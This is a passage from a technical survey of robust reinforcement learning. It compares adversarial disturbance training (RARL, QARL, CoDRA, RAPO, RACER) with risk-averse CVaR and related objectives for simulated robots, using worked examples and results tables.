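Episode CVaR also depends on where the episode starts. If the first example began at the choice instead of one step earlier, episode CVaR would favour the certain 0 too. The wind farm settles its account every 15 minutes, so its episodes have a natural start and end. A walking robot may run for hours, and where the designer divides that time into episodes would affect which risks the robot takes.

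## Training against a learned disturbance adversary

An agent trained on CVaR learns caution from the bad outcomes that happen to occur in training, while adversarial training adds bad outcomes on purpose. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) turned this idea from control theory into a method for neural networks, usually called RARL.

Training against a disturbance adversary rests on the premise that an error in the simulator's physics acts like an extra force. For example, extra friction pushes against a foot's motion. A torso 1 kg heavier than expected moves like the original torso with an extra downward force of about 10 newtons and another force opposing each acceleration. A policy that performs well under all such forces should therefore perform well when the physics changes.

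### The game and its updates

At each step, both agents observe the same state. The protagonist chooses motor commands, the adversary chooses forces, and the simulator applies both. The protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so the game is zero-sum. Its ideal solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

Computing an exact equilibrium takes far too long when actions are continuous, so RARL alternates between two phases:

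1. It holds the adversary fixed and updates the protagonist for several rounds.
2. It holds the protagonist fixed and updates the adversary for several rounds.

The adversary has to keep learning, or the protagonist could specialise in countering one fixed pattern of pushes. Pinto and colleagues trained both agents with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much a policy can change in one update.

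The adversary pushes on points that the designers choose because the robot is vulnerable there, such as the feet. It does not act through the robot's motors. In the pendulum task, where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push a leaning pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further. Against the one-legged Hopper, it pushed horizontally while the foot was in the air. While the foot was on the ground, it pushed upwards, which reduced the foot's grip.

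### A force limit in place of a percentile

Pinto and colleagues start from a CVaR objective, but they apply it to uncertainty about the physics. If ρ(P) is a policy's mean return under physics P, the objective is

E[ρ(P) | ρ(P) ≤ Q_α(ρ)],

where Q_α is the α-quantile of ρ across the possible physics. This is the average of ρ over the worst fraction α of physics, whereas a distributional critic's CVaR averages over bad luck within one set of physics.

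An earlier method, EPOpt, pursues this objective by sampling masses, frictions and other parameters and training on the worst episodes. Anyone using it must list in advance what might change. RARL instead uses the adversary to find bad episodes, and the limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α. A higher limit corresponds to a lower percentile, and a limit of zero corresponds to ordinary training.

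For example, suppose the chance of a fall during a brisk walk is spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 across wet floors. On the worst half of floors it averages 0.225, so the walk's CVaR at 0.5 across floors is 12 − 32 × 0.225 = 4.8. An adversary that can raise the chance to 0.225 gives the same value. If it can raise the chance to 0.29, the matching CVaR level is about 0.07. The matching level depends on how floors vary, which RARL does not estimate, and Pinto and colleagues give no formula for converting a force into a CVaR level.

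They also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task. If the adversary can knock the robot over at any speed, every crossing returns −20, so the protagonist can't learn from its returns which speed is better.

### The 2017 results

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and 50 without. The table shows the average return of the best policy from each group, tested without disturbances.

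| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best return was 7 per cent higher on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The best of 50 policies is a poor guide to a typical training run, but RARL's average over all 50 was higher on every task except the easy pendulum, where the two methods were equal. Adversarial training therefore did almost no harm to performance under the nominal dynamics. As with the risk-averse walking robots, a gain without any disturbance suggests that the method also helped the agent learn the task.

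In one robustness test, the researchers froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies held up better than ordinary ones, as expected, since they had trained against similar adversaries. The tests with changed mass and friction are stronger evidence because neither had changed during training. RARL policies did significantly better across the range of masses, and the ordinary policies lost much more return when friction changed. When both changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL policies earned more return in most combinations.

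The ordinary policies trained without disturbances, so these tests can't show whether a learned adversary works better than random pushes.

### Instability in a system with one number

The alternating updates can fail even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and exact gradients, as Zhang, Hu and Başar showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In their example, the state is a single number x, which grows by a factor of 2.7 per step if neither agent acts. The controller and the adversary each push in proportion to x, and the adversary is penalized in proportion to the square of its push.

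Suppose the controller starts by reducing the factor to 0.63, so x shrinks steadily without disturbances. The controller's penalty for the state and control effort is 22.2x² per step, while the adversary's penalty for raising the factor to 1 is about 12.6x² per step. As the factor approaches 1, x hardly shrinks and the adversary's total net gain grows without limit, so its updates drive the system into instability.

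A more defensive controller, with a factor of −0.27, keeps the system stable while the adversary trains. The penalty on the disturbance outgrows the adversary's gains before the system becomes unstable, so the adversary learns a moderate disturbance. The adversary then stays fixed while the controller trains, and the penalty is subtracted from the objective that the controller minimises. A larger x increases the penalty, so the controller can lower its objective without limit by letting the system drift towards instability.

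Zhang and colleagues address this by finding the adversary's best response before every small update to the controller. They proved that this converges to the equilibrium if the initial controller can already withstand the worst disturbance, which is a demanding condition. In the example, any factor between −1 and 1 is stable without disturbances, but only factors from about −0.3 to 0.47 withstand the adversary.

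RARL caps the adversary's force instead of penalizing it, so the adversary can't push arbitrarily hard and this exact failure doesn't occur. However, its agents also take turns training against a fixed opponent, and either one can learn a response that works only while the other stays fixed.

### A car that learned little from its adversary

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could alter the acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values.

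With zero-sum training, some cars became too conservative, and others never recovered from early failures. The strongest disturbance was almost always the most harmful, so the adversary applied it constantly. The car then overfitted to that one pattern and handled other disturbances poorly.

Against newly trained adversaries, the RARL cars earned about the same reward as a baseline car trained without disturbances. In tests with slower steering and with different distances between the axles, most adversarially trained cars drove less efficiently than the baseline and left the road more often.

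Too little data may explain part of this. The researchers matched training time rather than the number of simulated steps. After 5,000 shared iterations, the baseline learned from another 40 million steps, while the RARL protagonist's updates used about 8 million, going by the reported batch sizes.

### Starting with a clumsy adversary

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leave the force limit alone and change how skilfully the adversary uses it. In their method, QARL, the adversary chooses a push a in state s with probability proportional to

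exp(−J(s,a)/α),

where J(s,a) is the protagonist's expected return after that push and α is a temperature. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 4 and another leaves it with 8.8. At α = 48, the adversary chooses the more harmful push 52 per cent of the time, so it is almost random. At α = 4.8 the figure is 73 per cent, and at α = 0.48 it is nearly 100.

Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it as far as possible while keeping the protagonist's expected return above a threshold and changing the distribution of temperatures only slightly at each update. If the return drops below the threshold, the temperature stays where it is or goes back up.

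Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each. All figures are changes relative to soft actor-critic (SAC) trained without an adversary. Robustness is the return under changed properties such as mass and friction, without an adversary.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy updates to escape poor solutions | −16.6% | +20.0% |
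| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised as the protagonist improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The study discusses both undisturbed returns and returns against a newly trained adversary, and it is unclear which of these "performance" refers to. Either way, every adversarial method except QARL lost some performance. Gradually raising the adversary's skill worked much better than gradually raising its force.

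A four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze by crossing a zone where the adversary controlled the wind. RARL converged to a policy that failed the task. QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others, and it could withstand winds up to four times as strong as in training.

The designers still had to set the force limit by hand for each task. The limits ranged from 0.0005 for a two-link pendulum to 600 for the wind in the maze, because higher forces on the most sensitive systems made the protagonist's policy collapse.

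### Making large pushes expensive

In another approach, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer discouraged strong disturbances by adding a bonus to the adversary's reward for every disturbance below the maximum. While the car still drives poorly, a gentle disturbance does nearly as much damage as a strong one, so the adversary earns more reward by choosing the gentle one. As the car improves, stronger disturbances do enough extra damage to outweigh the lost bonus.

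One of the four adversarial versions combined the bonus with fictitious self-play, in which each agent trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the opponent's latest policy. Only this version consistently improved safety, though it slightly reduced driving reward. It had no failures against newly trained adversaries.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid having to choose a bonus. In their method, CoDRA, published in March 2026, the controller minimises and the adversary maximises a ratio:

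(total discounted cost) / (total discounted squared force).

Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, so the adversary benefits from pushing harder only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force. Doubling the force quadruples its square, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. The controller's objective is effectively unchanged.

The ratio can also lead the adversary to push too weakly. Suppose an undisturbed episode has cost c₀ and a push of size w adds kw². The ratio is then c₀/w² + k, which rises as w shrinks, so the adversary would do best with a tiny push. It gains from a large push only when the push makes the cost jump, for instance by causing a fall. In practice, the program adds 1 to each total it divides by, which weakens the incentive for tiny pushes.

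Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two pendulum tasks with 20 training runs per method. On the double pendulum, a fall ended the episode and added a penalty. CoDRA had the lowest cost at every level of constant sideways force. At a force of 4, its cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL. It fell in 8 per cent of episodes at that force, while the main competitors fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78 per cent of episodes and its advantage almost disappeared.

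With no disturbing force, CoDRA's cost was 0.08, about one thirtieth that of ordinary deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The DDPG agent had evidently not mastered the task even without disturbances, so much of CoDRA's lead must come from better learning.

On the single pendulum, which had no fall penalty, CoDRA was not the best method in any of the conditions below. The figures are average costs, so lower is better. "Worst mass" means the combination of cart and pole masses with the highest cost.

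| Method | No force | Force of 6 | Worst mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| DDPG with random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| DDPG with random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

The version with random forces addresses the gap in the 2017 tests. On the double pendulum, random pushes improved greatly on plain DDPG but did not match CoDRA's learned adversary in tests with new forces of up to 4. Under changed masses, CoDRA had no clear advantage over random pushes, because its average lead was within the variation between runs. With a light lower link and a heavy upper link, CoDRA was among the worst methods, at 6.17 compared with 1.65 for the best.

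### Reweighting simulators instead of pushing

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the pushing agent with a pessimistic calculation. Their method, RAPO, published in April 2026, computes the worst average value of the next state over all probability distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the training distribution:

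max over η ≥ 0 of { −(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η }.

V is the critic's estimate of the value of a possible next state. The calculation weights each state in proportion to exp(−ηV), so states with low values count more. Solving for η at every step would be slow, so a network learns to predict it.

RAPO also trains on a set of simulators with different physics, and gives more weight to those where the policy does badly. It multiplies each simulator's initial weight by exp(−βh), where h is the average value of the states the simulator leads to, and a second divergence limit determines β. Suppose two equally weighted simulators represent a normal and a waxed floor, and the brisk walk has a value of 8.8 on the normal floor and 2.4 on the waxed one. At β = 0.2, the waxed floor gets 78 per cent of the weight and the normal floor keeps 22 per cent, so training does not concentrate entirely on the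 worst case.

On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath trained with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled to between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then tested from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Inside the training range, RAPO nearly matched ordinary PPO. Outside it, PPO collapsed, RARL was unstable and EPOpt was conservative, while RAPO's return declined only modestly. Removing either the pessimistic values or the simulator weighting made RAPO less robust.

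A harder task was to steer a load hanging from a drone along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The changed test used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, with random forces and torques up to twice as large.

| Method | Error, training range | Error, changed test | Crashes, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with random physics | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
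| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RARL did better than PPO in the changed test but worse than simply randomising the physics. The errors exclude crashed episodes, which makes methods that crash often look better than they are. The crash rates are also less certain than they look. Kim and Sreenath report running 20 episodes, but crash rates of 12 and 16 per cent don't correspond to a whole number of crashes in 20 episodes. Even with no crashes in 20 episodes, RAPO's true crash rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

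### Easing off when the robot is about to fall

A limit on force or probability is the same in every state, but a push that is harmless to a robot standing firmly can knock over one that is already tipping. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each state and action, so that the protagonist can still earn the worst-case return plus a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the undisturbed return. If the undisturbed return is 10, the worst-case return is 2 and the fraction is 0.75, the protagonist must still be able to earn 8. The experiments disturbed the agent's observations rather than its physics.

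Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, apply a similar idea to forces. In their method, RACER, published in September 2026, the adversary's reward is

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) grows when, for example, the torso drops too low or leans too far. The adversary loses reward while the robot is in such a state, so it has a reason not to keep it there. Wu and colleagues argue that pushing a robot that is already falling teaches it little.

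In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner trained against three adversaries. One weakened its disturbances in risky states, another strengthened them, and the third ignored risk. The runner earned the highest reward, with the least variation between runs, against the adversary that weakened its disturbances. The adversary that strengthened them severely destabilised training.

RACER also adds a small penalty for disagreement between the two critics of soft actor-critic. The agent learns from the lower of their two estimates, which can be far too low if disturbances make the critics disagree strongly.

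In the final test, each frozen protagonist faced a new adversary trained against it. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five runs. The SAC figures come from training without an adversary, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Walker, running | Hopper, standing | Cheetah, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 |
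| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 |

On a fourth task, balancing a pole, SAC, RARL, QARL and RACER all scored about 498. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but five runs are too few to establish that it is better. On the walker, it beat QARL by 46, only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. QARL clearly outperformed RARL in its own study but scored slightly lower than RARL on two of the four tasks here.

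Wu and colleagues also measured returns without an adversary while changing properties such as mass, friction and joint damping, and RACER again had the highest average return on all four tasks. Training against an adversary that eases off could in principle give the robot too little practice at recovering from a stumble, but the tests against new adversaries, which had no incentive to ease off, show no sign of this.

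## When risk aversion protects against changed dynamics

CVaR also involves an adversary, but this one doesn't require training a network. By the robustness guarantee given earlier, CVaR at level β is the lowest mean return E[wZ] that an adversary can cause by multiplying the probability of each outcome by a factor w of at most 1/β. The limits on this adversary determine which changes in the physics a CVaR policy protects against.

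### The opponent inside CVaR

To prove this, let q be the β-quantile of the return Z. Let w* equal 1/β on the worst fraction β of outcomes and 0 on the rest, so that E[w*Z] is CVaR. (If several outcomes tie at q, w* takes a value in between there.) Any other allowed w also averages 1, so

E[wZ] − E[w*Z] = E[(w − w*)(Z − q)].

Where Z is below q, w* is already at its maximum, so neither bracket is positive. Where Z is above q, w* is 0, so neither bracket is negative. The product is therefore never negative, so no choice of w gives a lower mean than w*.

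For the brisk walk at β = 0.25, the opponent raises the chance of a fall from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives the CVaR of −0.8 found earlier. The shuffle has only one outcome, so its value stays at 6. On the waxed floor, the chance of a fall tripled to 0.3, so any β of one third or less accounts for that change.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from outcomes to dynamics. Its opponent multiplies the transition probability at every step by a factor, and the product of these factors along any complete path can be at most 1/β. This product is a weight w on the whole path, so the lowest mean return the opponent can cause is the episode CVaR. At β = 0.1, the opponent can make one event ten times as likely, ten events each 1.26 times as likely, or a hundred events each 1.023 times as likely.

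Nested CVaR gives the opponent a new budget at every step, a correspondence that Chow and colleagues credit to Osogami (2012). This explains the earlier example of ten coin flips. At level 0.5, the opponent can double the probability of tails on each flip, so every flip comes up tails. This multiplies the probability of ten tails by 1,024, while episode CVaR allows a factor of at most 2.

The equivalence holds only if the opponent can remember earlier transitions. The printed definition lets each factor depend only on the time and the current transition, but the proof lets the opponent choose the weight on each path freely. Suppose two coin flips pay 1 each for heads, and the agent passes through the same state between them whatever the first result. CVaR at 0.75 is 0.67, but an opponent that can't remember the first flip can lower the mean only to 0.83. The effect of a heavier torso doesn't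 depend on earlier transitions either, so for such changes CVaR is still a valid lower bound on the mean, but a looser one.

Their planning algorithm, which tracks how much of the budget is left, has held up less well than the equivalence. A counterexample from 2023 showed that it can return a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to step-by-step choices by the opponent that no single weighting of whole paths can reproduce, which can make the algorithm overestimate a policy's CVaR. They also found a problem in which no single budget-tracking policy is best for every starting level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes a different flaw. On paths that the opponent has given probability zero,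 the algorithm plans for the worst possible result of every later step, even though the agent could maximise its mean return there without lowering its CVaR.

Chow and colleagues also tested policies on maps that differed from the one used for planning. An agent had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and one move in twenty went in a random direction. They planned one policy to minimise mean cost and another to minimise CVaR at level 0.11, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs on the changed maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy's cost was only about 4 per cent higher.

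The equivalence doesn't strictly cover this change, because putting an obstacle in a free cell causes crashes where none could happen before. The caution still transferred because the agent had learned from random moves in training to keep its distance from obstacles, and the same distance helped when the obstacles moved.

### Events with probability zero

The guarantee doesn't cover new outcomes, because the opponent works by multiplication, and zero times ten is still zero.

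In a deterministic simulator, with a deterministic policy and a fixed start, there is only one possible path, so CVaR equals the mean at every β. Training at β = 0.1 then offers no protection against a changed mass, because a heavier robot moves in ways that had probability zero in training. A force adversary can produce such motions because it applies forces to the body rather than reweighting the paths that were already possible. Ma and colleagues moved their risk tests from the standard MuJoCo robots to the danger zones because the standard tasks are deterministic. Armengol Urpí and colleagues added random penalties to their robot tasks for the same reason, but the penalties made only the rewards random, not the motion.

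Adding a little noise to the motion makes new positions possible, but it helps less than one might expect. Take a single step

s′ = s + a + w,

where s is the position, a the action, w Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the return is s′. CVaR at 0.1 is s + a − 1.75σ, which is the mean return under a constant push of 1.75σ in the bad direction. With σ = 0.1, the push is 0.175. An adversary with a force limit of 1 pushes by 1, however small the noise is.

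| Noise σ | Push equivalent to CVaR at 0.1 | β equivalent to a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 0.175 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0 | 0 | none |

No critic can learn the worst 10⁻²³ of outcomes from data.

Longer episodes widen the gap because independent noise partly cancels over time. If the return is the final position after 100 such steps with σ = 0.1, CVaR at 0.1 corresponds to a total push of 1.75, or 0.0175 per step. The force adversary can push by 1 at every step, for a total of 100.

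In this example, both opponents subtract the same amount from every action, so neither changes what the agent does. Caution changes the agent's choice only when some actions are more exposed to disturbances than others. Suppose a robot has to work near an edge. It loses 1 point per metre of distance from the edge and 100 points for a fall, and random slips with σ = 0.1 m can carry it over. The table shows the distance that maximises each objective, and how often a robot at that distance falls if a constant push moves it towards the edge.

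| Objective | Distance | Falls, no push | Push of 0.2 m | Push of 0.4 m | Push of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.35 m | 0.03% | 7% | 71% | 100% |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 0.41 m | 0.002% | 2% | 47% | 100% |
| Mean, against pushes of up to 1 m | 1.35 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |

CVaR makes a fall count ten times as much, but this adds only 6 cm of clearance because large slips are rare. That still prevents about three quarters of the falls under a push of 0.2 m, with almost no drawback, but it barely helps against larger pushes. The robot trained against an adversary is safe under all these pushes, but it stays a metre further away even when there is no push.

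Risk aversion can also protect against changes that a force adversary can't produce, such as more frequent power cuts or less favourable grid prices, because the opponent inside CVaR can raise the probability of any random event in the simulator. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) make a related objection in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, that force adversaries represent one kind of disturbance and may not protect against others.

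### Variance penalties and exponential utility

The standard-deviation penalty that Clavier and colleagues used on their walking robots also corresponds to an opponent. Instead of capping each factor w, suppose the opponent has to keep its average squared change small:

E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ.

The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the changed and the original distribution, so the allowed distributions form a "ball" of radius ρ around the original. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the return. Since E[w] = 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

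E[wZ] = μ + E[(w − 1)(Z − μ)] ≥ μ − √ρ·σ.

The opponent reaches this bound with w = 1 − √ρ(Z − μ)/σ, which shifts probability towards outcomes in proportion to how far they lie below the mean. Maximising the mean minus c standard deviations therefore guards against an opponent confined to a ball of radius c². Clavier and colleagues give the multiplier on the standard deviation as ρ, although their Cauchy–Schwarz step produces √ρ. Their best penalties of 2 and 5 thus correspond to radii of 4 and 25.

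The formula is exact only while no w is negative, that is, while the best outcome is at most σ/c above the mean. The brisk walk meets this condition up to c = 3. At c = 1, the opponent makes a fall four times as likely, as with CVaR at 0.25, and the value is again −0.8. At c = 3, a fall is certain and the value is −20. Above c = 3, the opponent can't lower the value any further, but the formula's result keeps falling as c increases, which explains the earlier score of −39.2.

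Bell-shaped returns reach the limit much sooner. If the best outcomes are three standard deviations above the mean, the formula is exact only for c up to a third. Penalties of 2 and 5 then guard against something worse than any distribution in the ball. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give the exact value for any radius:

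max over τ of { τ − √((1 + ρ)·E[max(τ − Z, 0)²]) }.

Only outcomes below the threshold τ enter the average, so unusually good returns no longer count as risk once the radius is large enough.

Exponential utility, one of the oldest ways to model risk aversion, matches an opponent that pays for its changes instead of facing a fixed limit. For a caution level θ > 0,

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θZ)] = min over Q of { mean of Z under Q + (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) }.

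P is the original distribution, Q the changed one, and KL(Q‖P) the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A larger θ reduces the opponent's penalty for changing the distribution. Its best choice is to reweight the original probability of each outcome in proportion to exp(−θZ). At θ = 0.1, this raises the chance of a fall on the brisk walk to 0.73 and lowers the mean to −11.4. Adding the penalty of 11.3 gives the walk a value of about −0.1. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) derives this identity for a single transition, and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) uses it for whole episodes. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) pairs a class of risk measures with penalties in the same way. Kim and Sreenath's pessimistic value, described in the previous section, uses a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty.

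The relative entropy penalty for a lasting change grows with the length of the episode. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) uses the fact that the relative entropy of a path is the sum of the average relative entropies of its steps. With Gaussian noise, a constant push of size u adds u²/(2σ²) at each step. For a push of 1 and σ = 0.1, that is 50 per step, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero.

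Like CVaR, chi-squared and relative-entropy opponents therefore cannot produce outcomes that had probability zero. Huang and colleagues contrast these opponents with ones limited by total variation or Wasserstein distance. A total-variation limit of 0.1 lets the opponent move a tenth of the probability to the worst state that exists, even if the robot never reached it in training. If a fall returns −20, a robot whose crossings always returned 12 would then value them at 8.8. A Wasserstein limit restricts how far, on average, the opponent may move the next state. In the one-step example, a limit of 1 lowers the mean by exactly 1 at any noise level, just as the force adversary does.

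Queeney and colleagues used a transport limit of this kind in a training method that needs no adversary in the environment. The robot collects its data undisturbed, and the program replaces the recorded next state with a nearby worse one when it computes a training target. They measure distance relative to the recorded movement, so making every component of that movement 10 per cent larger counts as a distance of 0.01. In disturbed tests on control tasks with safety limits, their agents kept to those limits much better than standard safe agents did.

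Risk aversion by reweighting is more likely to help when the training environment is already random. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested exponential utility on a grid world that represents problems such as dispatching vehicles. Changes in demand mostly alter how often familiar requests arrive, and reweighting can represent that kind of change. Their agent performed better than ordinary SAC under shifted conditions and no worse under the original ones. Raising SAC's entropy bonus gave even more robustness but worse performance in the original conditions. Enders and colleagues calculate that their method is better than raising the bonus if performance in the original conditions gets at least 37 per cent of the weight. The agent chose from a list of actions, so the result may not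 carry over to motor control.

### Where the critic's spread comes from

The results for the walking robots are harder to explain. Their simulators were deterministic, yet penalising the spread of returns made the robots more robust to changed mass, so the spread must have come from something other than the physics.

One possible source of spread in the returns is the policy itself. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that in a deterministic environment the return distribution comes entirely from the agent's own random choices. The agents of Clavier and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues sample the next action when they compute training targets, so their critics learn this spread. It acts like motor noise, which lets the opponent bias the robot's motor commands, and some changes in mass have a similar effect. But the protection is small in long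 episodes. If the noise in each command has a standard deviation of 0.3 and its effects add up over 100 steps, CVaR at 0.1 guards against a constant bias of about 0.05 per step, whereas doubling the mass halves the acceleration from every command.

A cautious agent can also remove this spread by acting less randomly. Armengol Urpí and colleagues chose a mostly deterministic actor because extra randomness conflicts with risk aversion. The 2018 work on exploration recommends optimism in deterministic tasks, because a wide spread there shows how much the agent could gain by choosing better. The entropy bonus in SAC-style agents keeps some randomness in the policy. Clavier and colleagues include this bonus in the return, so its variation adds to the spread they penalise.

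Varied starting positions make returns differ between episodes, which matters for episode CVaR. They matter less for a per-state critic, because it receives the current state as an input, and in a deterministic task that state and the policy determine the rest of the episode.

That leaves the critic's own errors, which enter its training targets. *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that these errors accumulate in the predicted distribution, especially early in training and for unfamiliar actions. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the variance of one network's quantiles is a biased measure of true randomness while the network's weights are still uncertain. Penalising the spread would then steer the robot towards actions whose results the critic predicts consistently, which could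 explain why the penalties also improved returns when the physics was unchanged.

An ablation by Clavier and colleagues suggests that such errors can carry useful information about fragility. They trained a quantile agent to balance a pole on a cart and tested it with poles of other lengths. The cart's physics are deterministic, and the agent computes its targets from the best-rated action, so neither the environment nor the policy adds randomness. Penalising the spread of the predicted returns only during training gave good results near the original length but poor ones with longer poles. Penalising it only at test time gave lower returns overall, but they fell less as the pole grew longer. Doing both gave the best results.

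This may be because small differences in position lead to very different returns near the point where the pole falls, so the critic's estimates spread out there. An agent that avoids spread would keep away from that point, and the extra margin would help with a longer pole or a heavier body. If so, the robustness is real, but β and c don't set its size as they would with true randomness. It depends on the network and the amount of training, and it should shrink as the critic becomes more accurate. None of the mass tests checked whether it does.

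Designers who want CVaR to cover a change in mass can randomize the mass during training. If each episode draws a mass between 0.8 and 1.2 times the normal value, the returns vary with the mass, and the opponent at β = 0.1 can put all the weight on the worst tenth of those masses. It cannot put weight on a mass of 1.5 times the normal value, because training never includes one.

Keeping the random quantity fixed for a whole episode also lets the opponent bias the motion more with the same budget. It uses part of its budget at every step it biases when the noise is fresh each time, but only once when the noise is a random constant. If the push in the 100-step example is drawn once per episode, again with σ = 0.1, CVaR at 0.1 covers a constant push of 0.175 per step instead of 0.0175. The agent has to apply CVaR to whole episodes, or at least be unable to observe the push, because a critic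 that receives the push as an input learns a return distribution with no spread left to reweight.

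## How far the two approaches have been compared

No published study appears to have trained both a risk-averse agent with a distributional critic and a policy against a disturbance adversary on the same tasks, then tested them under the same changes. Some studies come close to this comparison.

Researchers in each field mostly compare their methods with similar ones. Wu and colleagues tested RACER against four other adversarial methods and plain soft actor-critic (SAC), but not against any risk-averse agent. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* mainly compares its agents with their risk-neutral versions. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, Luo and Delage used two risk-averse and two risk-neutral baselines. Enders and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of risk-sensitive agents compare them only with risk-neutral counterparts.

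A joint test is harder to set up because the task must include a body for the adversary to push and outcomes that vary enough for a risk measure to matter, and the standard walking-robot tasks are deterministic. Adding randomness doesn't always help. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage dropped some robot tasks from an earlier study because a robot that could walk in either direction sometimes earned a high return by wandering near its starting point. They say that designing tasks with a clear and practically relevant risk-averse goal is a research problem in itself.

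### A CVaR constraint and a minimax agent

The 2024 study of expectiles by Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues came fairly close to comparing the two approaches. It tested a risk-averse agent alongside M2TD3, which trains for the worst physics in a preset range. But the risk-averse agent had no distributional critic, and only M2TD3 had trained on varied physics.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* compares M2TD3 with CPPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that keeps CVaR above a threshold. CPPO has no distributional critic. The paper's table gives average returns under the nominal physics, with standard errors over five runs.

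| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.2 ± 0.6 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| CPPO | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,164 ± 511 | −6.1 ± 0.3 | 980 ± 20 |
| PPO, random physics | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.8 ± 1.4 | 1,000 ± 0 |
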